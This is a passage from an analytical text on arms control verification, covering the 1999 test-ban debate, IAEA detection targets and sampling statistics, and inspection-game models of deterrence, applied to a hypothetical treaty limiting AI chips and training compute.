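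A cheater might also muffle a larger explosion by setting it off in a big enough underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. The surrounding rock then absorbs less of the force, and the tremor is much weaker. The Joint Chiefs had estimated in 1963 that a tremor of magnitude 4.0 could come from 1 kiloton in granite or from 50 to 100 kilotons with decoupling. On those figures, a test well above the network's one-kiloton goal could look like one below it. Supporters of the treaty answered that decoupling was much harder in practice than on paper, because the tester would have to dig an enormous cavity, dispose of the rock without satellites noticing, and keep radioactive gases from leaking out. Russia therefore probably couldn't hide a 50-kiloton test this way, though a hidden one-kiloton test was harder to rule out.

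Critics also complained that the treaty never defined a nuclear explosion. The Clinton administration held that the treaty banned any test with a nuclear yield, a position known as "zero yield". Some senators feared that Russia would interpret the ban more loosely and carry out tiny tests that the United States denied itself. The administration replied that Russia had accepted the American interpretation during the negotiations. That was a reasonable answer about what the treaty meant, but it did not make violations easier to detect, because no seismometer can distinguish an explosion with no nuclear yield from one with a yield of a few kilograms of TNT. Allowing tests of up to a kiloton would have reduced the number of undetectable violations, because most tests too small to detect would have been legal.

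The treaty's monitoring network was far from complete in 1999, so senators had to judge it largely from its plans. The administration could reply that the treaty was years from taking effect and that the United States had its own seismic stations in the meantime. Critics had a stronger argument about on-site inspections, because a country accused of cheating might persuade enough of the council's members to block an inspection.

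### Other reasons for voting no

Besides verification, opponents worried that a permanent ban could leave the United States with a defective warhead that it was not allowed to test. The country had last tested a weapon in 1992 and was relying on laboratory experiments and computer simulations to check that its ageing warheads still worked. The directors of the weapons laboratories told senators that this programme was promising but that they would need years to confirm that it worked. Clinton had promised to be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if a test became necessary, but opponents doubted that a president would ever do so.

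This concern made the verification problem worse, because a treaty that the United States kept and Russia secretly broke would put only American weapons at risk. CIA director John McCone had similarly written in 1963 that a ban would stop American weapons from improving with no guarantee that the Soviet Union would stop too.

Party politics also mattered. Salon's *Nuclear spanking* (1999) reported that many people saw the vote as meant to embarrass Clinton, whose relations with the Republican leadership had collapsed. In the *Gore Statement on US Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty* (International Information Programs, 1999), Vice President Al Gore accused senators of choosing "partisanship over statesmanship" and noted that four former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty. But partisanship does not easily explain the opposition of Richard Lugar, a Republican who had supported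 earlier arms treaties. A commentary in the Congressional Record (1999) called his decision the treaty's "kiss-of-death" because nobody could imagine a two-thirds majority without him.

After the vote, Republican opponents said that the United States should continue its own moratorium on testing, according to the International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999). A voluntary moratorium has no verification, so a senator who preferred one to the treaty could not have been worried only about undetected Russian tests. This preference has some logic, because a country can end a moratorium as soon as it becomes suspicious, without having to prove anything. Colonel Smith took nearly the same position in 1963. The position makes most sense for someone who fears being bound by the treaty more than missing a violation of it.

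Krass had noticed a similar pattern in the Reagan administration, where some officials publicly called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable while opposing any such ban. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has developed a fuller theory of why people disagree about verification. In 1999 the technical doubts were real, but better seismometers would probably not have won another 19 votes, because they would not have settled concerns about the reliability of American warheads or improved the Republicans' relations with Clinton. Doubts about verification mattered more as a respectable reason for wavering senators to vote no, especially since the short timetable left the administration little chance to answer them.

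### What later evidence showed

General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs whom Clinton had asked to study the senators' objections, reported in January 2001. He recommended ratification, along with more money for monitoring and a joint review by the administration and the Senate every ten years. He said the president should be prepared to withdraw if a review left grave doubts that the treaty was still in the national interest. These reviews were a sensible response to the fear of being trapped in the treaty, but the Senate never voted on it again.

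In 2002, a panel of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, found that the network, once complete, could reliably detect and identify explosions down to about 0.1 kilotons in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America, if no one tried to hide them. The panel thought a country that did try to hide a test could not count on concealing anything above 1 or 2 kilotons. It also judged that secret tests below those limits would threaten American security much less than a world in which every country was free to test.

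A second panel, which had ten more years of data, concluded in 2012 that a tester in those same regions would have to keep even a fully decoupled explosion below 1 kiloton for the chance of detection to be no more than 10 per cent. The critics of 1999 were therefore right that some tests would escape detection, but they had probably exaggerated how large those tests could be. Both panels also thought the United States could maintain its warheads without explosive tests if it paid for the necessary work. The Academies could not settle whether a country should accept the remaining risk.

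The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017, including the first, which American intelligence put at less than a kiloton. But North Korea announced its tests and had little reason to muffle them, so these detections are poor evidence of how well the network would detect a hidden test.

### The tremors of June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of secretly testing nuclear weapons. In a post that day, quoted in The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* (2026), he wrote that China had prepared for tests with yields "in the hundreds of tons" and had used decoupling to hide its activities. He said one test took place on 22 June 2020.

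The head of the organisation that runs the monitoring network replied the same day. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear weapon test at the time of the alleged test, and later analysis had not changed this finding. But he said the network could detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The alleged test could have been smaller than that even without decoupling.

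On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, put the alleged test at 9:18 Greenwich Mean Time, with a magnitude of about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. In a second statement that day, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events at 9:18, 12 seconds apart. He said they were far below the 500-tonne level, so it was impossible to judge their cause with confidence from this data alone.

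China denied the accusation. Its ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's first statement in its defence, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But that statement was weaker evidence than Li suggested. The Joint Chiefs estimated in 1963 that muffling an explosion, known as decoupling, makes it look 50 to 100 times smaller. By that estimate, a muffled test of 300 tonnes would look like an ordinary one of 3 to 6 tonnes, about a hundredth of the size that the network can identify. The network would very probably have missed such a test, so its failure to identify one should hardly change anyone's suspicion of China.

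The American case is also hard for outsiders to judge. PISM (2026), a Polish research institute, infers that American analysts have high confidence in the accusation, because their assessments date from the Biden administration and no authorised member of Congress has disputed them. This is thin evidence, because other governments cannot examine what those members have seen. The tremors fit a small muffled test but do not rule out a natural cause.

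Floyd's organisation had made a dispute like this more confusing by promising too much. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2025) said in October 2025 that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". His statements four months later were more careful, and more useful to a government that has to decide what to conclude when the network detects nothing.

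Inspectors who visited the site soon after the tremors might have found radioactive gas or signs of recent digging. After nearly six years, they would have much less to find. No member could have requested an inspection in any case, because the treaty's inspection rules apply only once it enters into force. Before that can happen, nine more countries, including the United States and China, must still ratify it.

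## How do nuclear inspectors set numerical detection targets?

The IAEA has to set numerical targets because its inspectors need to know how many containers to open and how soon to come back, whereas senators can argue about whether verification is "adequate" without giving a figure.

Most inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) take place in countries that joined the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons. These countries may run reactors, but they let inspectors check their uranium and plutonium. The objective of the standard inspection agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, is to detect in good time any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material to weapons or unknown purposes. The agreement does not specify how much material is significant or how quickly a diversion must be detected, so the IAEA had to define both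 itself.

### How much, how soon and how surely

In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which it might be possible to make one nuclear bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) to contain 25 kg of uranium-235. These figures allow for the material a bomb-maker would lose in producing and shaping the metal. They came from an IAEA advisory group of experts who had in mind a country's first bomb. Both amounts go back to a 1967 United Nations report.

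The time limits depend on how quickly a state could turn each material into the metal parts of a bomb. Plutonium metal needs little work. Plutonium in used reactor fuel takes longer, because the fuel is intensely radioactive and the state would first have to extract the plutonium chemically. In its 2001 glossary, the IAEA set three detection goals to match:

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal (2001) |
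|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxides, other compounds or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The times in the third column assume that the state has already built its secret factories, practised with substitute materials and made all the other parts of the bomb. Even so, the goal for metal looks loose, since a state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have its bomb parts ready about three weeks before the next one. The 2022 edition leaves out the three fixed goals but keeps the estimated times, which the IAEA still uses to plan how often to inspect.

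The third set of numbers covers the chance of detection. In 2001 the IAEA used 90 per cent as its "high" level and 20 per cent as its "low" level, and it has since added a medium level of 50 per cent. Inspectors might check fresh reactor fuel at the medium level, for example. The IAEA set the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent or less in 2001, and now gives 1 per cent as a typical value.

The IAEA's percentages, quantities and time limits are planning goals that it uses to decide how much inspecting to do. The 90 per cent level does not follow from physics or from a calculation of how likely detection must be to deter a government from cheating. The IAEA made no such calculation because it regards deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable" and expects only that better detection will deter more. Missing a goal means that inspectors have less assurance than they wanted. It is not evidence that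 anyone has diverted material.

### Checking a sample

Inspectors rarely have time to check everything, so they check a random sample. The method works for anything they can count, including AI chips.

Suppose an operator has declared 100,000 chips at one site and secretly moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. By the arithmetic given earlier, those 1,000 chips could perform 10^24 operations in about a month. The inspectors pick serial numbers at random from a list and ask to see those chips.

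Let *N* be the number of chips on the list, *m* the number missing and *n* the number that the inspectors check. Each missing chip has a chance of *n*/*N* of being in the sample, so it escapes with a probability of 1 − *n*/*N*. The chance that all *m* of them escape is about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*m*. If the inspectors are willing to accept a probability *b* of missing the diversion, they can set this expression equal to *b* and solve for *n*:

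*n* ≈ *N*(1 − *b*^(1/*m*))

The IAEA uses the same formula. For a 95 per cent chance of detection, *b* is 0.05, and the inspectors need to check about 299 chips, or 300 if they always round up, as the IAEA does. They need to check 70 for a 50 per cent chance and 23 for a 20 per cent chance.

The inspectors can check 0.3 per cent of the chips and have about a 95 per cent chance of finding a gap, because they need to find only one of the 1,000 gaps. The size of the site hardly matters as long as the same proportion is missing. If 10,000 chips out of a million were missing, about 300 checks would still give a 95 per cent chance of detection.

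But the required sample grows quickly as the violation shrinks. If 100 of the 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to check about 2,950 for the same confidence, and if only one were missing, they would have to check 95,000. So anyone choosing a sample size must first decide how small a violation is worth finding.

For nuclear material, the significant quantity sets how large a diversion inspectors must be able to detect. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. If a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a state could take 8 kg by emptying four of them. Inspectors would have to check 88 containers to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

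A more careful cheater could take half the plutonium from each of eight containers. About 50 checks would then be enough to include one of the eight, but the inspectors would need an instrument that can tell a half-full container from a full one. They therefore split the sample, using quick tests on many containers to find empty ones and slower measurements on a few to find small shortfalls.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they recognised a missing chip only 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because the operator had replaced it with a convincing dummy, 299 checks would give a 91 per cent chance of detection instead of 95. The IAEA's list of ways to conceal a diversion includes using dummies and borrowing material from another site for the day of the inspection. An operator with two data centres could borrow chips from one for an inspection of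 the other, unless inspectors visited both at once or sealed the chips in place.

### Measuring what nobody can count

A reprocessing plant chops up used reactor fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates out the plutonium, some of which is always in tanks, pipes and waste. Plutonium in liquid form has no serial numbers, so the operator has to measure it, and the inspectors check the measurements.

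They then draw up a balance by taking the plutonium that was in the plant at the start of the period, adding what came in and subtracting what went out. This gives the amount that should be there at the end. The material unaccounted for is the difference between that amount and the amount they measure. Even when no plutonium has been diverted, the difference is rarely zero, because every measurement is slightly wrong. Inspectors therefore have to decide when a shortfall is too large to be a measurement error.

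The standard error measures the typical size of the combined error. If the errors follow a bell curve, a plant where no material has been diverted will show an apparent loss of more than 1.65 standard errors only 5 per cent of the time. Inspectors who accept a 5 per cent false-alarm rate can therefore set the alarm threshold at 1.65 standard errors.

A diversion of exactly 1.65 standard errors would set off this alarm only half the time, because the measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be caught 95 per cent of the time, the diversion has to be another 1.65 standard errors larger, or about 3.3 in all. (With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent the figure rises to about 4.)

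In a small plant this may be good enough. But the error grows with the amount of plutonium passing through the plant, while the quantity needed for a bomb stays the same. The IAEA's published standard for a plant that separates plutonium is an error of 1 per cent. The agency set this figure in the 1970s from operating experience and considers it achievable in normal conditions.

Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. One per cent of that is 80 kg, so a diversion would have to reach about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for a yearly balance to reveal it with 95 per cent probability. If someone took 8 kg over the year, the balance would raise the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if nobody had taken anything.

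An operator with excellent instruments might reduce the measurement error below 1 per cent, but meeting the detection target for 8 kg would require an error of about 0.03 per cent.

Drawing up a balance every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect, because the measurement error on a month's plutonium is smaller than on a year's. If the error was still 1 per cent, inspectors could expect to detect a loss of about 22 kg in a month, which is nearly three significant quantities. Monthly balances help less against slow diversion, because a badly calibrated scale is wrong in the same direction every month and measuring more often does not cancel the error.

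The IAEA calls accounting its most important measure, but it also uses cameras, seals and radiation detectors at the exits. Someone who took 8 kg from Rokkasho would have to get it past these as well, so the real chance of detection is probably a good deal higher than 6 per cent. It is also much harder to calculate, because surveillance has no comparable detection figure. Inspectors at a plant of this size meet their target only by combining accounting with surveillance, since accounting alone is too weak.

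### Are the targets strict enough?

Some critics think 8 kg is far too much. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, called the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium technically indefensible. The group proposed cutting them about eightfold, to about 1 kg of plutonium or 3 kg of uranium-235.

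The change would greatly increase the work of inspection. In the store of 200 containers, a single container would now count as holding more than enough plutonium for a bomb, so inspectors would have to check 180 containers instead of 88 to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the theft of one. At Rokkasho, the yearly balance would have to be accurate to about 0.004 per cent.

The IAEA defends the 8 kg figure as an estimate of the plutonium a country would need for its first bomb, including what it would waste in making it, rather than the minimum that could explode. This is reasonable for a beginner, but it fits poorly with the conversion times the IAEA uses to set detection deadlines. Those times assume a state that has already built and tested everything it needs, and such a state might well have designers who could manage with less plutonium.

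Governments with large nuclear industries, by contrast, felt over-inspected and kept asking for more efficiency, Larrimore recalls in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*. He had been technical secretary of the project that wrote the Safeguards Criteria, the detailed rules that from 1991 applied the same targets to the same kinds of plant everywhere. Critics called the rules too prescriptive, but he defends them as a way to make inspections consistent after they had varied from place to place. The IAEA also did not have to say which governments it trusted, because the rules were based on the assumption that any state might have a secret factory ready to turn stolen material into bomb parts.

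An eightfold cut would probably not have improved inspections much at large plants, where the IAEA could not meet even the existing target by accounting. It would have made more difference in stores of countable items. But the critics and the governments were both arguing about declared material, which was not the source of the IAEA's worst failure.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, but in 1991, after the Gulf War, the world learned that it had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme. Allison and Herzog (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the inspection system had largely missed the programme, for which Iraq had used undeclared sites and bought equipment abroad. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq nearly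 developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections.

The numerical targets could not have prevented this, because every formula in the previous pages starts from a list of items or a measured stock, and a secret plant is in neither. Even if inspectors had checked all of Iraq's declared uranium and found everything in order, a government that suspected a hidden enrichment plant should have remained almost as suspicious.

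Iraq's agreement, like others of its type, covered all the nuclear material in the country, declared or not. In practice, though, inspectors concentrated on declared sites and had few means of looking for others. Allison and Herzog add that North Korea's activities in the early 1990s exposed a similar weakness in checking whether a state's declaration was complete.

Larrimore concedes that the Safeguards Criteria suited states that wanted to keep their promises, but were not enough for cases such as Iraq, North Korea and Iran. This is a large concession, because states that want to keep their promises least need inspecting. The Criteria were still useful, because they made it risky to take the easiest route to a bomb, which was to divert a country's own declared material. Iraq had to build a separate programme, which was slower and more expensive, and had not produced a weapon by 1991.

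### The Additional Protocol and the state-level approach

The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993. Its governing board approved some changes in 1995 under existing legal powers. The rest needed new powers, so in 1997 the board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to sign in addition to its existing agreement.

An Additional Protocol requires a state to declare much more, including its uranium mines and some sites that hold no nuclear material, and gives inspectors wider access. Where they suspect secret work, inspectors can wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and have a laboratory look for traces of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal past and present work. The IAEA still depends on national intelligence agencies for tips about where to look. Baker says inspectors investigate suspect sites much more often in countries with the protocol, because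 the political barrier to doing so is much lower.

If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared activity in such a country, it can conclude that all the nuclear material there remains in peaceful use, a conclusion it first drew in 1999. It can then inspect the country's declared sites less intensively, because diverted material is less useful to a state that has no secret plant to process it.

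In the early 2000s the IAEA also began drawing up a separate plan for each country, an approach it now calls the state-level concept. Its analysts work out the plausible ways that country could obtain enough material for a bomb. One route might be to take used fuel from a declared store, extract the plutonium secretly in a declared plant and turn it into metal at a hidden site. The IAEA can then set a detection target for each step and concentrate on the steps that matter most. A cheater has to get through every step, as Milburn and Watman argued in 1979 about secret missiles.

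The plans take account of six factors, such as the country's nuclear industry, its technical skills and how well it has cooperated, but not the government's intentions. Larrimore describes the principle as "differentiation without discrimination". A country with no enrichment plant and a long record of cooperation doesn't need the same inspections as one with a large nuclear industry and a history of refusing access. But the IAEA keeps these plans confidential, so outsiders find it harder to judge whether it is treating a country fairly than they did when every plant of the same type had the same rules.

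Baker finds that inspections under the Additional Protocol have had no known major failures, whereas the older system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under the stronger systems, and a programme that nobody has discovered would not appear in the record. States can also decline to sign the protocol, and a government planning a secret programme has good reason to do so.

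### What an AI agreement would have to define

The reference agreement would need its own significant quantity, and governments would first have to choose the unit. They could count missing chips or undeclared operations, and undeclared operations are closer to what the agreement restricts. Either number would need regular revision because developers keep finding ways to train a given model with less compute, whereas the amount of plutonium in a simple bomb has changed little since 1967.

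For chips, the time limit for detection would depend on the quantity missing. In the nuclear table it depends on the material, and a state needs about as long to prepare 16 kg of plutonium metal as 8 kg. But a run that takes 1,000 chips 29 days would take 10,000 chips about three days, if the developer used them equally well. A goal of detecting missing chips within a month might therefore be enough if 1,000 were missing but too slow if 10,000 were.

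Governments would also have to decide what counts as evidence and how long operators must keep it. If inspectors visited a data centre four times a year on random days, and could recognise a secret 29-day training run only while it was happening, they would have about a 28 per cent chance of visiting during it. If the operator had to keep a tamper-proof record of the data centre's traffic for a year, a single visit might reveal the run, though perhaps too late to stop it.

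An AI agreement would need a detection target for secret computing as well as for missing chips, because an operator could keep every chip in place and use some of them for a secret job. Inspectors can count chips as they count containers, and at an honest site the count should match the list exactly. Estimating the work the chips have done is more like measuring plutonium in a tank, where some error is expected. Suppose the verifier's estimate of the total work done by 100,000 chips in a year had a standard error of 1 per cent, a figure invented for illustration. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the verifier would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a secret job that used about 3.3 per cent of that work. That is about 4 × 10^25 operations, roughly ten times the estimate for training DeepSeek-R1. Checks on individual jobs could do better, but a large data centre could have the same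 problem as a large reprocessing plant, where a small percentage error hides a violation that matters.

All these targets would apply to declared chips. Inspectors cannot randomly sample the many existing chips that have no known owner, so governments would need a separate target for hidden sites. They would have to base it on how well intelligence agencies and supply records could reveal such sites, with much less data to work from.

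## Can a modest chance of being caught deter cheating?

The IAEA set its detection targets without calculating how high they had to be to deter a government. The simplest version of that calculation compares what a government expects to gain by cheating with what it expects to lose. A fairly small chance of detection can deter a government that would lose much more if caught than it would gain by cheating.

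### The deterrence threshold

Let *G* be what a government gains if it cheats and nobody notices, and *L* what it loses if it gets caught, both compared with complying. If the detection probability is *d*, cheating is worth on average

(1 − *d*)*G* − *dL*

A government that cares only about this average will comply when it is below zero, which happens when

*d* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

If the loss from getting caught is nine times the gain from cheating, any detection probability above 10 per cent is enough for deterrence. The probability has to exceed 50 per cent if the loss equals the gain, and 90 per cent if the gain is nine times the loss.

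Two experts can therefore agree on how well a monitoring system works but disagree on whether it is good enough. A 40 per cent chance of detection would deter a government that stood to lose twice what it could gain, because its threshold is 33 per cent, but not one that stood to lose only as much as it could gain.

*Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (Lippitz and Strait, 1989), a report from an American nuclear weapons laboratory, adds false accusations to this calculation. A government that complies may be accused anyway, which makes complying less attractive. If the false-alarm rate is *f*, and a wrongful accusation brings the same loss as a deserved one, the threshold rises to (*G* + *fL*)/(*G* + *L*). A heavy penalty can therefore make up for weak detection only if false alarms are rare. With a loss nine times the gain and a false-alarm rate of 10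 per cent, the detection probability has to exceed 19 per cent instead of 10.

Inspections can also deter by making a violation more expensive to hide. If hiding it costs *c*, whether or not the cheater is caught, the threshold falls to (*G* − *c*)/(*G* + *L*). When the gain equals the loss and concealment costs half the gain, the required chance of detection falls from 50 to 25 per cent. IAEA inspections probably raised Iraq's concealment costs.

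When Lippitz and Strait wrote, the United States wanted the right to inspect suspicious Soviet sites at short notice, though many Americans expected the Soviet Union to stop inspectors from ever finding anything. The two analysts thought such inspections might still deter cheating but could also backfire. Washington might wait for inspectors to confirm a satellite photograph instead of accusing Moscow on the photograph alone, and the Soviet Union could use the delay to move or hide the evidence.

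### Several chances to catch the same project

Small chances of detection accumulate over a long project. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent each year, independent of other years, the chance of escaping notice for five years is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent, which leaves about a 67 per cent chance of detection. Where the loss from being caught equals the gain from cheating undetected, these odds would deter a government from a five-year project but not from a one-year project.

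The years may well not be independent, because a site that was well hidden last year is probably still well hidden. Suppose there is an even chance that the other side will never be able to find the site, and that otherwise it has a 40 per cent chance of finding it each year. The chance of detection in the first year is still 20 per cent, but over five years it is only 46 per cent, which no longer exceeds the 50 per cent threshold. It would never exceed 50 per cent, however long the project lasted.

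Deterrence also weakens as a project advances. If each year's chance of detection is independent, a cheater faces a 67 per cent chance of being caught over the full five years. After two years without discovery, it faces only a 49 per cent chance over the remaining three, so a government that would have been deterred at the start might carry on if it were already two years in. This assumes that it could still stop without leaving evidence. A country that hid a large stock of AI chips before an agreement began would in effect be starting partway through.

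### Two months and one visit

So far the detection probability has been fixed, but an inspector chooses when to visit and a cheater can react. Mathematicians have studied this since the early 1960s with inspection games, models of an inspector with limited resources facing a party that may cheat. In a RAND memorandum, *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who could examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons leaving an assembly line or tremors under a nuclear test ban.

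The smallest game of this kind has two periods and one inspection. Suppose that a data centre's operator could carry out one secret training run, lasting a month, in either of two months. The inspector can visit once and will recognise the run only while it is going on. The operator gains 1 from an uncaught run, loses 1 if caught and gets 0 for complying. It also sees whether the inspector came in the first month. The table shows what the operator gets:

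| | Operator cheats in month one | Operator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in month one | −1 | +1 |
| Inspector saves the visit | +1 | 0 |

The +1 in the right-hand column is there because an operator who has seen the inspector use the only visit can safely cheat in the second month. If the inspector has saved the visit, they will use it in the second month, so the operator complies.

If the inspector visits in month one with probability *p*, cheating at once is worth 1 − 2*p* to the operator and waiting is worth *p*. To keep the larger of these values as low as possible, the inspector makes them equal by setting *p* to one third. The operator then expects to gain one third either way. By the same reasoning, the operator should cheat in month one with probability one third.

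These strategies form an equilibrium, so neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Yet the operator attempts a secret run five times in nine and gets caught only once in nine. Cheating persists because no predictable behaviour is stable. If the inspector expected the operator to wait, it would save its visit, and the operator would then do better to cheat at once. If it expected the operator to cheat at once, it would visit at once, and the operator would do better to wait.

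A heavier penalty reduces the operator's advantage but doesn't remove it. If the penalty were 9 instead of 1, the operator would still expect to gain one eleventh, because it could cheat safely after the visit.

Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives a general solution that includes Dresher's results. If the operator can cheat once in *n* months, the inspector has *m* visits and the penalty equals the gain, the operator expects to gain

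C(*n* − 1, *m*) / [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* months out of *n*. Over 12 months, that comes to about 0.85 with one visit, 0.42 with four and 0.18 with six. It reaches zero only if the inspector can visit every month.

### Announcing the odds

In the game above, the inspector gains more from catching a cheater than from compliance. That may be true of a customs officer, but a government would rather its treaty partner complied than catch it cheating, because cheating shows that the treaty is failing. Suppose the inspector loses half as much from a caught violation as from a missed one. The inspector then has less reason to visit in the first month, so the operator cheats in that month two thirds of the time. The inspector's expected loss is two thirds of the loss from a missed violation.

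The inspector can do better by announcing the odds of a visit in month one but keeping the date secret. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, pointed out that the inspector is free to announce its plan, while the operator, having promised to comply, cannot openly threaten to cheat. If the inspector commits to visiting in month one with a probability just above one third, the operator does slightly better by waiting. The operator then cheats only if the visit comes in month one, which happens about a third of the time, and the inspector's expected loss falls by half. The operator gains about as much as before and is never caught.

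But the announcement works only if the operator believes it. If the operator is going to wait, the inspector would rather save its visit for month two, and an operator who suspects this will cheat at once. Von Stengel therefore imagines using a roulette wheel, or another device whose odds both sides can check, to determine whether the inspector visits. *Inspection Games*, a survey of the field by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), calls this kind of commitment "leadership" and considers it a natural fit for inspection problems. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) argue that, under reasonable assumptions, a party that knows the inspection procedure in advance will comply even when alarms are sometimes false.

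Von Stengel also suggests that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspections instead of a number. In the two-month example, the wheel could send the inspector each month with a probability just over a half, regardless of what happened the month before. The average is still about one visit in two months, but the visits never run out, and cheating in either month has an expected value below zero, compared with a gain of a third under a fixed quota of one visit. Under this scheme, though, the operator has to accept two visits about a quarter of the time. The quota of three or seven inspections that governments debated in 1963 therefore had a weakness besides its size, because a cheater could wait until the year's inspections had run out.

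In *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, Wittman (1989) argues that the better the verification technology, the less often governments will use it. One possible reason is that more reliable inspections can reach the required detection probability with fewer visits. If that probability has to exceed 50 per cent and a visit reveals cheating only 60 per cent of the time, the inspector has to visit in more than 83 per cent of months. If a visit always reveals cheating, visits in just over 50 per cent of months are enough. A fall in inspections therefore does not by itself show that a government has stopped caring about compliance.

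O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* explains how good verification can produce doubtful evidence. A more reliable system gives a government more reason to trust an alarm, but also more reason to think that the other side would not have dared to cheat. In an invented example, a weak system catches 60 per cent of violations and has a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, and the other side cheats 30 per cent of the time. An alarm then means a 72 per cent chance of cheating. If a better system catches 90 per cent of violations, has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and reduces cheating to 2 per cent, an alarm means only a 27 per cent chance. American officials wanted verification that gave unambiguous evidence, but in this example the system with the more ambiguous alarms is plainly better, because the other side cheats far less often.

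### Modest odds in arms control debates

People who relied on deterrence usually asked for more than a mere possibility of detection, which Dewey accused SALT's supporters of settling for. Milburn and Watman gave modest odds of detecting each stage of a secret missile programme, but these combined to an overall chance of detection of about 94 per cent. In the SIPRI book of 1985, Krass wrote that verification should pose "a credible threat of discovery", though he opposed trying to guarantee detection.

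The test-ban talks of 1963 came closer to what Dewey described. McNamara thought six to ten inspections a year would be enough, while Colonel Smith's more generous estimate gave six inspections a 3 in 100 chance of finding a violation. If Smith was right, six inspections would have deterred only a government that expected to lose more than 32 times as much if caught as it could gain by cheating. That ratio is not absurd for a small underground test, which might have taught Soviet designers little and, if discovered, would have freed the United States to resume its own testing. But the whole argument then depends on a ratio that nobody in Washington could measure.

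### What the threshold leaves out

The formula assumes that a government knows its chance of getting caught. In practice the government has to guess, and the verifier's secrecy may lead it to guess wrong. States keep their satellites' capabilities secret so that others cannot evade detection, but a system with a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation will not deter a government that thinks the chance is 10 per cent.

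The verifier has to guess too, because it does not know how its rival values the gain and the loss. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) describes an earlier model in which both sides knew these values, and then ways to drop that assumption. One is to aim for as much "excess deterrence", or safety margin, as possible. The margin may have to be wide. If the verifier's best guess is that the loss equals the gain, but the true ratio could be three times higher or lower, the threshold could be anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent.

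Different parts of a state may also stand to gain or lose different amounts from cheating. Lippitz and Strait mention "multi-faceted governments" as one reason nobody can calculate the threshold precisely, and note that some violations could be acts of insubordination. A weapons laboratory might gain money and prestige from a secret project while the rest of the country bore most of the penalty. A 10 per cent chance of detection might then be enough to deter the government as a whole, while the laboratory might be deterred only by a 50 per cent chance. Krass suggested in the SIPRI book that officials in a highly centralised state are less likely to undermine an agreement once its leaders have decided to keep it, though he did not think this made such states more trustworthy. The problem could be worse for AI, because private companies carry out many of the largest training runs. Under the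 reference agreement, each government would have to deter its own companies as well as restrain itself.

To deter cheating, a penalty has to be large and likely to follow detection. If only half of all detections lead to a penalty, a 20 per cent chance of detection deters no better than a 10 per cent chance with a penalty that always follows. The Soviet Union built the Krasnoyarsk radar where American satellites could see it, so the prospect of detection evidently did not deter the Soviet government, perhaps because it expected its explanation to be accepted.

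Finally, the formula assumes that a cheater who gets caught loses the gain. If detection comes too late for that, the cheater keeps the gain and pays the penalty, so the detection probability has to exceed *G*/*L*:

| Penalty compared with gain | Detection needed if it comes in time | Detection needed if it comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times as large | Over 10 per cent | Over 11 per cent |
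| Equal | Over 50 per cent | Even certain detection is not enough |
| One ninth as large | Over 90 per cent | Even certain detection is not enough |

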